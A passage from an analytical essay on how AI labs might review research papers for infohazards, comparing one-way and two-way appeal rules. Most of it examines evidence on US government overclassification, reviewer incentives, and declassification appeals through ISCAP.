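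Lopsided appeal numbers are not a fault in themselves, though. In the previous section's example, the first review made more than nine wrong refusals for every wrong clearance. If people appealed every mistake and nothing else, appeals for release would outnumber objections by the same ratio.

Allowing appeals toward openness may not overwhelm reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) noted that US defence officials had reported few, if any, formal challenges to classification. Researchers at an AI lab might appeal more often, however, because their careers depend more on publishing than civil servants' careers do.

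Repeated appeals are a more serious problem, because they again let the most optimistic reviewer decide. In the same example, the first round of appeals releases about 33 safe papers for every dangerous one, the second about ten, and the third about three. If authors could appeal ten times and each reviewer judged afresh, 16 of the 40 dangerous papers would be released. A lab that thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal should allow only one appeal.

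Appeals against refusals also carry more risk of leaks, because the extra reviewers read something the lab wants few people to know. When somebody objects to a clearance, the reviewers read a paper that was about to become public anyway. Conjecture held that telling anybody about an infohazard gives it more chances to spread. By its own arithmetic, if each member of a five-person panel has a 99% chance of keeping all the lab's secrets, there is a 5% chance that at least one of them doesn't. That risk is real, but a standing panel of two or three people would reduce it, and the lab takes it on once for the whole panel.

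Authors also have informal ways to press their case, while a worried colleague may have only the formal objection. This is a fair reason to make objections easy. It is a weaker reason to deny authors a formal appeal, because informal pressure favours people with powerful friends, and an appeal would at least be open to everybody.

### Attackers, defenders and delay

Withholding a paper may cause harm if somebody needs it to protect against an attack, and the arguments above leave out this possibility.

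The question came up in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared mass-produced fake news and fake product reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from software security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. The critics argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show how easy replication was.

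Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the comparison was weak. In their framework, publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if they lack the knowledge and a good fix exists and is easy to spread. They place the people who gain most from a paper in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it.

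Programmers can often patch a software flaw in weeks and send out the fix automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought much of AI was more like locks. Criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. That judgment was about AI in 2020 and considered only security, not the other benefits of open science.

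Their argument supports caution, and some later work does too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and it warns that tools for finding software flaws help attackers as well as defenders. It leaves open many questions about the balance between attackers and defenders.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model from two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, but it covers the release of AI models rather than papers. Withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A state agency may be able to steal an AI model or use a foreign one, while a small team of volunteers who maintain public software may not. The paper assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. At its illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers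 and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

At those rates, 15% of sophisticated attackers and 25% of defenders would still lack a substitute after two years, so secrecy would be holding back a larger share of defenders. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because casual attackers have few substitutes and would get nearly the full benefit of release, and because a large enough irreversible loss can outweigh everything else. Each of the four release policies in the model came out best under some assumptions.

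Whatever the right rates are, the case for withholding a particular finding changes as other people discover it or start to need it. The first review happens when the lab knows least about either, and under a one-way rule a decision to withhold cannot be appealed later. The problem is worse when rival labs have the same finding. If four out of five labs withhold it, the fifth can still publish, and the other four are then withholding something already public. Shevlane and Dafoe warned researchers not to use the possibility that others will publish as an excuse to publish first, and suggested asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. That test is sensible before anyone has published, but it gives no reason to keep withholding a finding once it is public.

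### Where a one-way rule fits

The arguments for the one-way rule are strongest for a narrow class of findings. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped other countries defend against one. The harm would have been extreme and irreversible, and a few more years of study would not have made the blueprint safe.

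The case for a one-way rule depends on how common dangerous papers are as well as how much harm they could do. Suppose a lab applies the rule only to a class of about ten papers a year, half of them dangerous, and its reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as before. Refusing appeals for release would then withhold about one extra safe paper every three years and stop about one dangerous paper every five years. The break-even ratio would fall below 2, from 33 for all the lab's papers together. Almost anyone worried about infohazards would accept that trade.

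The result depends on keeping the class narrow. Conjecture made projects secret by default if they could conceivably advance capabilities. A class that broad would include many safe papers and raise the ratio again.

Even nuclear secrecy, the model for this kind of rule, allows information to be released. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes the "born secret" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons information is classified from the start but can become public after a formal evaluation.

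## Why reviewers lean toward secrecy, and how much is overclassified

In the model so far, reviewers make accidental mistakes at a fixed rate. Real reviewers also know which kind of mistake would hurt their careers. The best-documented example is the US government's system for classifying national security information, which officials have run under presidential orders since 1940 and several commissions have studied. That system allows appeals for release, so if its reviewers lean toward secrecy, a one-way appeal rule can't be the whole cause.

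Goitein and Shapiro (2011) describe the reviewers' incentives in detail in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that campaigns against excessive secrecy. Goitein discussed these incentives again when she testified to a Senate committee in 2023.

### What the reviewer stands to lose

An official who isn't sure whether her memo is sensitive has a personal reason to mark it secret. If it was harmless, some colleagues and historians lose a useful document, but nobody traces the loss to her. If she leaves it unmarked and a hostile government uses it, she may lose her job or face prosecution.

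Suppose the organisation thinks that one wrong release is as bad as R wrong refusals, and that a document has a probability p of being dangerous. It should want the document withheld when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (R + 1)

If R is 20, the organisation should want secrecy for anything with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. The official's own R is the penalty she expects for a wrong release divided by the penalty she expects for needless secrecy. If her R is 1,000, she withholds anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If she expects no penalty for needless secrecy, she withholds whatever she can imagine causing any harm.

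In 1956 a Defense Department committee reported that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for letting sensitive information out but rarely criticised one for protecting too much. A House subcommittee reached the same conclusion two years later. A former FBI official said it was a truism that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying."

The written penalties have become stricter since then. President Nixon's 1972 order allowed reprimands for officials who repeatedly abused classification. President Carter added suspension and removal for knowingly overclassifying, and President Obama's Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009 and still in force when Goitein testified, extended the penalties to negligence. Yet Goitein wrote in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023) that no classifier appears to have ever lost a job, or even the authority to classify, for overclassifying.

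One reason reviewers lean toward secrecy is that agencies rarely know who overclassifies. In 1994 a commission proposed that each agency appoint an ombudsman to check samples of classified documents and identify the people responsible for errors, but nobody carried out the proposal. Agencies must inspect their own classification programmes, but in fiscal 2017 almost a quarter of them didn't review any documents.

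Obama's order also requires agencies to rate staff who regularly handle secrets on how they classify and manage them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) inspects classification programmes across the government. Its *Report to the President* for fiscal 2016 found that only 39% of agencies rated everyone the rule covers. At one agency ISOO visited, 2% of the relevant staff had such a rating. At two others, the ratings covered how well staff protected secrets but not whether they had classified information correctly.

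Marking a document is also less work than clearing it. To leave a memo unclassified, an official has to read it and make sure nothing in it is sensitive. Former staff of the Secretary of Defense's office admitted that, under time pressure, they classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision. The executive order tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt about the need, but an official in a hurry has good reason to classify anyway.

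Secrecy can also benefit the person who imposes it. A retired intelligence official told a journalist that colleagues classified papers to get them read sooner, since readers picked up the most secret ones first. Former intelligence officers said the CIA had raised the classification of some material so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which belonged to another agency, couldn't see it. A former CIA officer described classifying an operation to shut out an internal critic. Softer penalties for leaks wouldn't remove these motives.

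People with a clearance may challenge a marking they think is wrong, and the order says agencies expect them to. Goitein and Shapiro found that in practice agencies neither encouraged challenges nor rewarded successful ones. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* recorded 721 formal challenges in a year when roughly four million people had clearances. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of them, and in earlier years most of its challenges had come from a single command in the Pacific. Six of the largest intelligence agencies reported a total of three challenges.

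Goitein and Shapiro's evidence is mostly statements by officials and commissions about the system. They don't compare agencies that punish needless secrecy with agencies that don't, which would hardly be possible if no agency punishes it. But the people they quote agree despite having little else in common. They include a Nixon-era solicitor general, members of the 9/11 Commission and former intelligence officers, several of whom were describing their own habits.

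### One decision, copied many times

*Original classification* is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Only 2,215 officials had the authority to make that decision in fiscal 2016. To classify information this way, an official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the information must fall into one of the order's categories, some of which are as broad as "foreign relations or foreign activities of the United States".

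Anyone else with a clearance who reuses the information in a new document has to mark that document too, which is called *derivative classification*. In theory the writer uses no judgment and either copies the marking from the source or looks the subject up in a *classification guide*, a list of what to treat as secret, at what level and for how long.

Agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions in fiscal 2016 and about 55.2 million derivative ones, roughly 1,400 for each original. A mistaken original decision reused at the average rate would have put needless markings on about 1,400 documents that year. The people who copy a marking aren't supposed to ask whether the first official was right, so their decisions don't add a second opinion. An AI lab would repeat its first judgment in the same way if it once decided that a topic was dangerous and then refused every later paper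 that touched on it.

The ratio of 1,400 is rough because agencies estimate the derivative figure from samples, and a document written in 2016 may copy a decision made years earlier. The derivative count also includes a lot of trivial material. When ISOO visited one agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most were email replies or forwards. In fiscal 2017 the ratio fell to about 845, because agencies reported 49% more original decisions and 10% fewer derivative ones. Officials' habits probably didn't change that much in one year.

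Anyone who wants to correct a bad original decision to classify information has to find the documents that copied it. A writer who draws on several secret sources must attach a list of them. In fiscal 2016 agencies checked 82,882 of their own documents for this list and found it in 71%. For most of the rest, a reader would have trouble working out who first decided the information was secret, or why.

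### Guides that leave the choice open

Derivative classification needs no judgment only if the guide is precise, and many guides aren't. Goitein quotes a 2005 State Department guide that told staff handling disputes the United States might mediate to classify information if publishing it could start or reopen an argument, "inflame emotions, or otherwise prejudice U.S. interests." Almost any frank remark about a foreign dispute might meet that standard. A writer using this guide is in effect making an original classification decision without the authority to do so, and is subject to the personal incentives described above.

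Classification guides can be much clearer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, merged all its guides into one. Entries explain why the information needs protecting, what damage disclosure might do, and how staff can discuss the subject without revealing anything secret, so a writer can tell which details are secret.

In its March 2017 *Principles of Classification Management for the Intelligence Community*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies not to base their classification guides on eliminating all risk, because doing so "encourages over-classification" and restricts the sharing of information. It told them instead to weigh how likely an adversary is to get the information, how valuable it is, and how much damage its loss would do, including whether the adversary could learn the same thing elsewhere.

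This is good advice, but Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out a weakness at the time. The guidance has no examples of information that a cautious official would classify and a sensible one would release, and he argued that without them each official can regard his own habits as sensible. The advice also wasn't new. A commission had recommended the same change of approach in 1994, and *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the 1997 report by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on secrecy, described a "growing recognition" that agencies needed to make it.

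Over-cautious guidance can produce too much secrecy even when reviewers follow it perfectly. ISOO used to score agencies' reviews of old records for release, and in fiscal 2016 the four agencies it assessed averaged 98. Yet in the government's main programme for records reaching 25 years old, reviewers released only 41% of the pages they read that year and 55% the next. ISOO concluded that reviewers were probably applying "overly risk-averse" guidance correctly. An AI lab that audits its reviewers only on whether they followed its policy could likewise give them excellent scores while they withhold far too many papers.

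### Reasons the order forbids

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The last two resemble the reputational and commercial reasons an AI lab might have for holding back a paper. Conjecture's policy also excluded reputation as a reason for secrecy.

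The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment is hard to enforce because it concerns motives. An original classifier must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do but does not have to write the description down, and normally nobody reviews the decision. Many documents that would embarrass an agency could also conceivably help an adversary, so an official who wants to hide the embarrassment can cite that risk, and may sincerely believe in it.

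The clearest cases of overclassification are those in which someone recorded the real reason for it. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on human beings if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Few officials would write that today, but some probably still think it.

Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general asked the Supreme Court in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that there was "massive overclassification" and that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassing the government. Senator John Kerry said much the same about the records he read for an inquiry into missing soldiers.

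The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 after more than a decade of secrecy, is a harder case to judge. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later said the government should have been open about the programme from the start. Goitein takes this as a strong hint that officials had feared the public's reaction. But the programme was meant to find terrorists, which is plainly a national security matter, so an official could have defended the classification without mentioning the public.

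The order sets penalties for breaking these rules, but no classifier appears to have received them. ISOO can require an agency to declassify information classified in violation of the order, but this helps only if someone reports the case. Otherwise the ban depends on staff knowing about it. In fiscal 2024, ISOO reviewed training at five agencies and found that one agency's course for derivative classifiers omitted some of the required material on the prohibitions.

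### Defining the thing to be counted

Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 without defining overclassification. The inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who had to check each agency's compliance, asked ISOO for a definition. ISOO answered that a document is overclassified if it fails any of the executive order's basic standards for classification. For example, a newspaper article fails because the government doesn't own the information, and an embassy dinner menu fails because it has nothing to do with national security.

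Aftergood, again for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the order permits secrecy but never requires it, since a practically unlimited amount of information "may" be classified. He thought the most important cases were documents that met the standard but that officials should still have released, because other agencies needed them or because the public had a right to decide on the policy. He gave the example of the CIA's use of waterboarding, which was not overclassified by ISOO's definition.

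ISOO's definition has the same drawback as judging an AI lab by its own standard, because almost nothing counts as a mistake if the standard is broad enough. Aftergood's definition avoids this problem, but it requires weighing secrecy against democracy, so two honest people could apply it to the same document and disagree.

### What officials have estimated

The most frequently quoted figures are estimates by people who had worked with secrets. Goitein and Shapiro collected several of them.

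| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| A Defense Department science task force, 1970 | The volume could fall by perhaps 90% | Scientific and technical information |
| Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan | 10% was legitimate protection of secrets | Classification in general |
| Senator John Kerry, 1993 | A couple of hundred pages at most still mattered, out of thousands of documents | Records on missing soldiers |
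| Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, 2004 | 50% | Defense Department information |

The four figures don't measure the same thing, and none came from a random sample. Kerry was talking about old records that might have deserved secrecy when new. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that Haave's 50% included documents that were properly secret but classified at too high a level. Her figure for documents that should have had no marking at all would be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

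The share of classified documents that should not have been classified also does not show how accurate reviewers are. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 70% of the first reviewer's refusals were wrong, although the reviewer withheld only 10% of the safe papers. With the same number of dangerous papers, half of the withheld papers would be safe if the reviewer withheld 4% of the safe papers, and 90% would be safe if the reviewer withheld 38% of them. Haave's and McDaniel's figures could therefore describe reviewers who are quite accurate or very inaccurate. To tell which, we would need to know how many documents officials considered and left unmarked, and nobody records that.

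The estimates still support the view that a large share of classified information is needlessly secret. The people who made them had read many secrets, which few critics can do, and officials have little obvious reason to exaggerate their own agencies' failings. But the estimates can't show whether the share is a third or nine tenths, or whether it has changed.

### What inspectors have found

Inspectors general can read classified documents and don't work for the people who wrote them. Under the 2010 Act, they reported in 2013 and again in 2016. The Justice Department's inspector general examined a small sample and, using ISOO's definition, "did not find indications of widespread misclassification," but did find many marking errors and officials who misunderstood the rules.

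Aftergood told Courthouse News that this was a useful exercise but missed the root of overclassification, which is poor judgment about what to classify. He was harsher about the Defense Department's review. In the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, he called it superficial and complained that it dealt mainly with how officials classify information and hardly at all with what they classify. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) tracked progress on 13 recommendations about policies and procedures, which tends to support his complaint.

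ISOO's own inspections have similar limits. In fiscal 2016 its inspectors read 752 documents at four agencies and found marking faults in 48% of them, most commonly a failure to mark which paragraphs were secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists errors in 34% of 161 documents from five agencies, most often a missing list of sources. Other documents gave the wrong duration for their classification or didn't properly identify the person who classified them.

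ISOO's inspectors do consider whether a document is over- or underclassified, but most of the errors they described were in form, so 34% is not the share of documents that were needlessly secret. The two rounds also covered different agencies, so the fall from 48% does not show an improvement. Four of the five agencies in 2024 mainly used other agencies' secrets and had created few of their own.

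A document can be marked correctly even when classifying it is absurd. In 2006 an American diplomat classified a paragraph describing a typical wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia, including which family holds a reception on which day. An inspector checking only whether the paragraph was marked correctly might find nothing wrong.

Marking faults matter indirectly. If no one has marked which paragraphs are secret, a later reader must either treat the whole document as secret or guess. If the duration is wrong, the document may stay secret for years longer than intended.

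ISOO read nine classification guides from the State and Commerce departments and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Two didn't name the right official or lacked a signature, two left out the level of secrecy for some items, and one handled release dates badly. The other three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. These three are the most likely to cause overclassification, for the same reasons as the State Department's 2005 guide. However, ISOO read only nine of more than 2,000 guides and didn't choose them to be typical. At another agency, the guide met the rules, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed.

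### When two people read the same document

The most direct test would give the same documents to several qualified reviewers, working independently, and count how often they disagree. NeurIPS organisers did this with machine learning papers in 2021, but nobody seems to have published such a study of classified documents. The closest is GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, for which auditors read 111 classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29, or 26%. They also found marking errors in 83% of the 111.

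GAO did not choose the documents at random, so the 26% applies only to those 111. The auditors may also have been wrong in some cases, since the officials who wrote the documents knew more about the subject. But the 26% measures how often outsiders with access disagreed with the officials on substance, so it is probably the most informative single figure available. It is about half of Haave's estimate from two years earlier.

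Other comparisons arose by accident. In 2004 the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of a biographical sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet that the Clinton administration had already released in full. The hidden parts showed that he drank scotch and pisco sours and liked parties. In 1971, before arguing the Pentagon Papers case, Griswold read the items that three agencies most wanted to protect and quickly decided that disclosing most of them would pose no serious threat. These examples show that reviewers can differ widely, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because people remember and repeat the ridiculous cases.

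Agencies also routinely disagree with one another. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), Lauren Harper describes a common pattern in which the State Department approves a document for release and the CIA overrules it. Harper blames the lack of an objective standard. The rule for settling these disagreements matters as much, because a document stays secret unless both agencies approve its release, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. The CIA may know something about its own sources that the State Department doesn't, and then it should win, but a rule under which the stricter agency always wins doesn't distinguish those cases from the others.

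### The case that officials make for caution

Officials who defend the present level of caution can point to some of the same evidence. The Justice Department's inspector general found no widespread misclassification, and reviewers fully upheld the marking in 88% of formal challenges in fiscal 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions in a year, down from more than 230,000 a decade earlier. The number of officials allowed to make such decisions also fell, to 1,491 by 2021.

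Reviewers can also argue that an outsider who finds a document harmless may be wrong. A foreign intelligence service might combine a dull fact with others it already has to work out something sensitive, and only someone who knows what the service has collected can judge that risk. This argument is sometimes correct, but it is very hard to refute in any particular case, and an official can use it to defend keeping almost anything secret, so it can't settle how much secrecy is right.

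The falling count of original decisions is weaker evidence than it looks. Agencies could make fewer original decisions because their guides already cover more subjects, and derivative decisions rose by 5% in the year that original ones reached their lowest point. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) warned that the quality of classification cannot be judged from changes in its volume. The evidence from challenges is also limited, because there were few of them and almost all came from one department.

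Classifying too much also harms security, and some military commanders have complained about it. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then led the command responsible for nuclear weapons, called excessive classification "an impediment to our ability to conduct our operations." The 9/11 Commission found that too much secrecy between agencies had made it harder to piece together warnings of the attacks. An official who considers the risks of releasing information but assumes secrecy has none overlooks these harms.

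Few people who oversee the classification system now defend it. In August 2025 ISOO's director wrote to the President about "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes the problem as chronic. The President and the leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the board's members.

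It is harder than it used to be to say how much is overclassified. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that ISOO's report for fiscal 2018 left out figures the office had always published. ISOO's director explained that agencies' data were difficult to collect and analyse, and the office had already found the derivative counts increasingly hard to verify. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article points out that the most recent government-wide counts of original and derivative decisions are still those for 2017. Harper wants Congress to make agencies count in a standard way and publish the results every year, and to have a task force define "damage to the national security", since every original decision depends on that phrase.

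## Appeals for release in US classification

People with access to a classified US government document can challenge its marking, and members of the public can ask the agency to release it. Both routes can lead to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995 and which can overrule any agency. The United States therefore has a two-way appeal rule for government secrets, but it still has a great deal of overclassification.

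### Challenges from inside

Section 1.8 of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which governs classification, requires agencies to set up procedures for anyone with authorised access who believes that information is "improperly classified or unclassified." Employees can use the section to argue either that a classified memo needs no protection or that an unmarked memo should be secret.

The challenger writes to an official who has original classification authority over the subject. According to ISOO's *Classification Challenges*, the challenger need only ask why the information is or isn't classified, or why it is classified at that level. An impartial official or panel must review the challenge, and the agency may not punish the challenger.

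The agency has 60 days to answer. If it needs longer, it must tell the challenger in writing when it will answer, and after 120 days without an answer the challenger can go straight to ISCAP. A challenger who is refused appeals within the agency first, then to ISCAP if the agency refuses again or doesn't reply within 90 days. National Archives' *Classification Challenges* gives the challenger 60 days to file with ISCAP after a final refusal or a missed deadline. An agency can decline to consider a challenge if somebody challenged the same information in the past two years or if the information is the subject of a lawsuit.

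Current and former officials who have signed nondisclosure agreements often have to submit what they write for *prepublication review*, and neither of the order's two appeal routes covers those submissions. A retired intelligence officer whose old agency blacks out a chapter of her memoir has to rely on the agency's own procedures or the courts. A scientist waiting for an AI lab to clear a paper is in much the same position, so the closest US equivalent to a lab's first review is outside the order's appeal system.

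Few people use section 1.8. Agencies reported 954 formal challenges in fiscal 2016, and across that year and the next there was about one challenge for every 62,000 derivative classification decisions. The Federation of American Scientists noted that 496 of the 954 came from US Pacific Command and only one from the Justice Department. About a quarter of agencies had no challenge procedure, although the order requires one. These counts are what one would expect if most insiders knew they had little to gain from a challenge, as the previous section described.

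The share of challenges in which reviewers overturned the classification also fell, from over 40% in fiscal 2015 to about 17% in 2016 and 8% in 2017. Markings may have improved, but one command filed half of all challenges, so a change of habit in a single office could have caused the fall.

Challenges rarely reach ISCAP. The panel received none in fiscal 2017 and one in fiscal 2024, which concerned information at the National Security Agency. The Information Security Oversight Office reported that the panel sided with the agency but told it to mark more precisely which passages were secret.

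### Requests from outside

*Mandatory declassification review* is the public's route. "Mandatory" means that the agency has to review the record, not that it has to release it. The deadlines come from the order and from federal regulations:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a specific record | Almost anyone | No limit |
| First decision | The agency | One year |
| Appeal inside the agency | The requester | 60 days after the refusal |
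| Decision on that appeal | A more senior official at the agency | Normally 60 working days; after 180 days the requester can go to ISCAP |
| Appeal to ISCAP | The requester | 60 days after the final refusal or the missed deadline |
| Decision | ISCAP | No limit |
| Petition to the President | The head of the losing agency | 60 days after ISCAP's decision |

The requester must describe the record well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort, so a request for everything about Cuba would be too broad. *Mandatory review for declassification*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the agency to read the record line by line, release what it can and give a reason for each passage it blacks out. Agencies can refuse requests for the sitting President's own papers, some intelligence files and records involved in a lawsuit. They also don't have to review a record again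 within two years.

The National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals* describes a further exclusion at the last stage of appeal. ISCAP has no power over nuclear weapons information, which a separate law protects. If a document contains both it and other classified information, the panel can rule only on the other information.

ISCAP has six members, all senior officials, who represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a seventh for cases about its own information. Deputies from these bodies meet about once a month, consult specialists and check what the government has already released on the subject. The members then vote.

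eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions* requires a majority of the panel members present to reverse an agency's decision, and members who abstain count as present. If six members attend, three vote for release, two vote against and one abstains, the document stays classified. If the agency loses, its head can ask the President to overrule the panel, and the information stays secret in the meantime. The order gives losing requesters no such right. The last step of this two-way system is therefore one-way, though agencies seldom get that far and a losing requester can start again after two years.

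### Rules that favour release

Under the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about whether it needs classifying, and they must choose the lower level of secrecy if they are unsure which level applies. Agencies must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification.

The order even does the opposite of a one-way rule, making refusals provisional and releases nearly final. Anybody can repeat a refused request after two years. Released information can be made secret again only if the head of the agency personally finds that this would prevent significant damage, and the government can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

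Some provisions favour secrecy. Officials must presume that information still meeting the classification standard needs protection, and that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information would do damage. The rule on doubt creates no right enforceable in court, so it depends on officials noticing and acting on their own doubts. On balance, though, the written rules lean toward openness and allow appeals in both directions. The estimates of needless secrecy in the previous section all concern systems without a strict one-way rule.

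Overclassification can therefore occur without a one-way rule. Appeals for release may still make a difference, because nobody knows how much the government would withhold without them. But the US system is less two-way in practice than on paper, and a right of appeal has little effect if people rarely use it. In the earlier example, two-way appeals cut the number of wrongly withheld papers from 138 to 71, but only because authors appealed every refusal. If they appealed one in ten, chosen at random, the lab would wrongly withhold about 131.

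### What agencies and the panel released

When people request a review, agencies usually release at least part of the material. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, republished the official totals for fiscal 2016, when agencies reviewed 248,413 pages under mandatory review. They released 117,453 in full and 92,678 in part, about 85% altogether. That is about twice the share they released in the bulk programmes, which mostly review records because of their age.

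The Information Security Oversight Office attributed the gap to review methods. Reviewers in the bulk programmes often pass or fail a whole document, so one secret sentence can keep fifty harmless pages closed. Reviewers handling requests black out the sentence and release the rest. The bulk programmes also handled about 400 times as many pages, so extending this method to them would take a lot of work.

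The 85% figure is approximate. For fiscal 2017 ISOO stopped publishing page totals because some agencies had been counting documents instead of pages, and it thought earlier years probably had similar flaws. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, reported that 7 of 13 inspectors general still found problems in 2016 with how agencies compiled their classification statistics. A page released in part may also be missing anything from one name to all but one sentence.

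With that caution, the share released seems to have been higher in the past. By the page counts in ISOO's *2003 annual report*, 96% of pages were released in full or in part. Reviewers may have become stricter since then, or requesters may have moved on to records that are harder to release.

Agencies often change their decisions when a requester appeals. ISOO estimates that between fiscal 1996 and 2017, agencies that had denied at least part of a request released the material in full in 38% of appeals, released it in part in 37%, and refused the remaining 25%. Review by a more senior official in the same agency was often enough to get material released.

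ISCAP's record over its first quarter-century is very similar. The totals in the table come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and ISOO's annual reports.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
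| Fiscal 2017 | 338 | 197 (58%) | 119 (35%) | 22 (7%) |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 (38%) | 57 (39%) | 33 (23%) |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

The yearly rates vary widely because a single appeal can contain many documents. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, and 18 of the 33 documents came from one of them, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The long-run figure of about three in four is more reliable. It was about the same by fiscal 2015, when the panel had released more information from over 1,800 of roughly 2,400 documents.

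William Burr, a historian who has filed hundreds of appeals, gave that earlier count in Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive. The Archive is a private research group that collects declassified records. Burr credits the panel's success to majority voting. Agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Department would refuse to release any part of thirty- or forty-year-old documents, and the other members would vote to release most of the text.

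In 1998, for example, the panel released in full a September 1964 memorandum to President Johnson from his national security adviser about authorising the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. Defense agencies had refused to release its substance.

The strictest agency on ISCAP has one vote instead of a veto. The panel's members all work for the same government and have access to secrets, so outsiders' ignorance of the risks can't explain why they release so much. Their record suggests that much of the original caution came from letting the agency with the most to lose decide alone.

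### Old records and chosen records

Requesters choose which records to pursue, so these appeals do not show that three quarters of all secrets should be public. Someone who has to name a specific document has usually worked out that it exists from a footnote or a neighbouring file, and has some reason to think the government could release it.

People who appeal for release tend to choose old records, partly because most of them are historians. Among the documents that the panel released in full in fiscal 2024 was a set from the Kennedy presidential library about US involvement in Laos in 1961, which an agency had withheld entirely. After sixty years, most sources have died and most plans have lapsed, so a high release rate for such papers is weak evidence about a memo written last week.

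The three people who received the most documents from the panel between 2015 and 2019 had success rates ranging from 69% to 96%. Michael Ravnitzky got at least part of 70 documents out of 73, Peter Pesavento 227 out of 244, and Burr 66 out of 95. All three went before the same panel under the same rules, so the difference probably reflects which records they asked for.

Selection also biases the results in the other direction. Agencies release the easy records at the first request, so the panel mostly sees records they refused to release, and ISOO thinks appeals involve more complex records. The panel would probably have upheld classification less often if it had reviewed a random sample of the requested records.

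Some appeals reach the panel because an agency missed its deadline. A release in such a case isn't a reversal, since the agency never made a decision. The long-run figure therefore includes both corrected mistakes and cases that the panel was the first to decide.

These caveats narrow the finding, but it is still damaging for the agencies. When someone with a good reason to ask persists for long enough, senior officials from across the government usually agree that at least part of the record doesn't need to be secret. This evidence doesn't cover new documents, which are what a research lab would be deciding on. The closest evidence for those comes from internal challenges. Recently, hardly anybody filed one, and reviewers upheld most of the markings that were challenged.

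### A queue of 1,200

In fiscal 2010 ISCAP had 221 appeals waiting. By the end of fiscal 2019 it had 1,286, and in August 2026 it still had over 1,200. In fiscal 2024 it received 34 new appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them. At that pace the queue would shrink by 24 a year and take about fifty years to clear.

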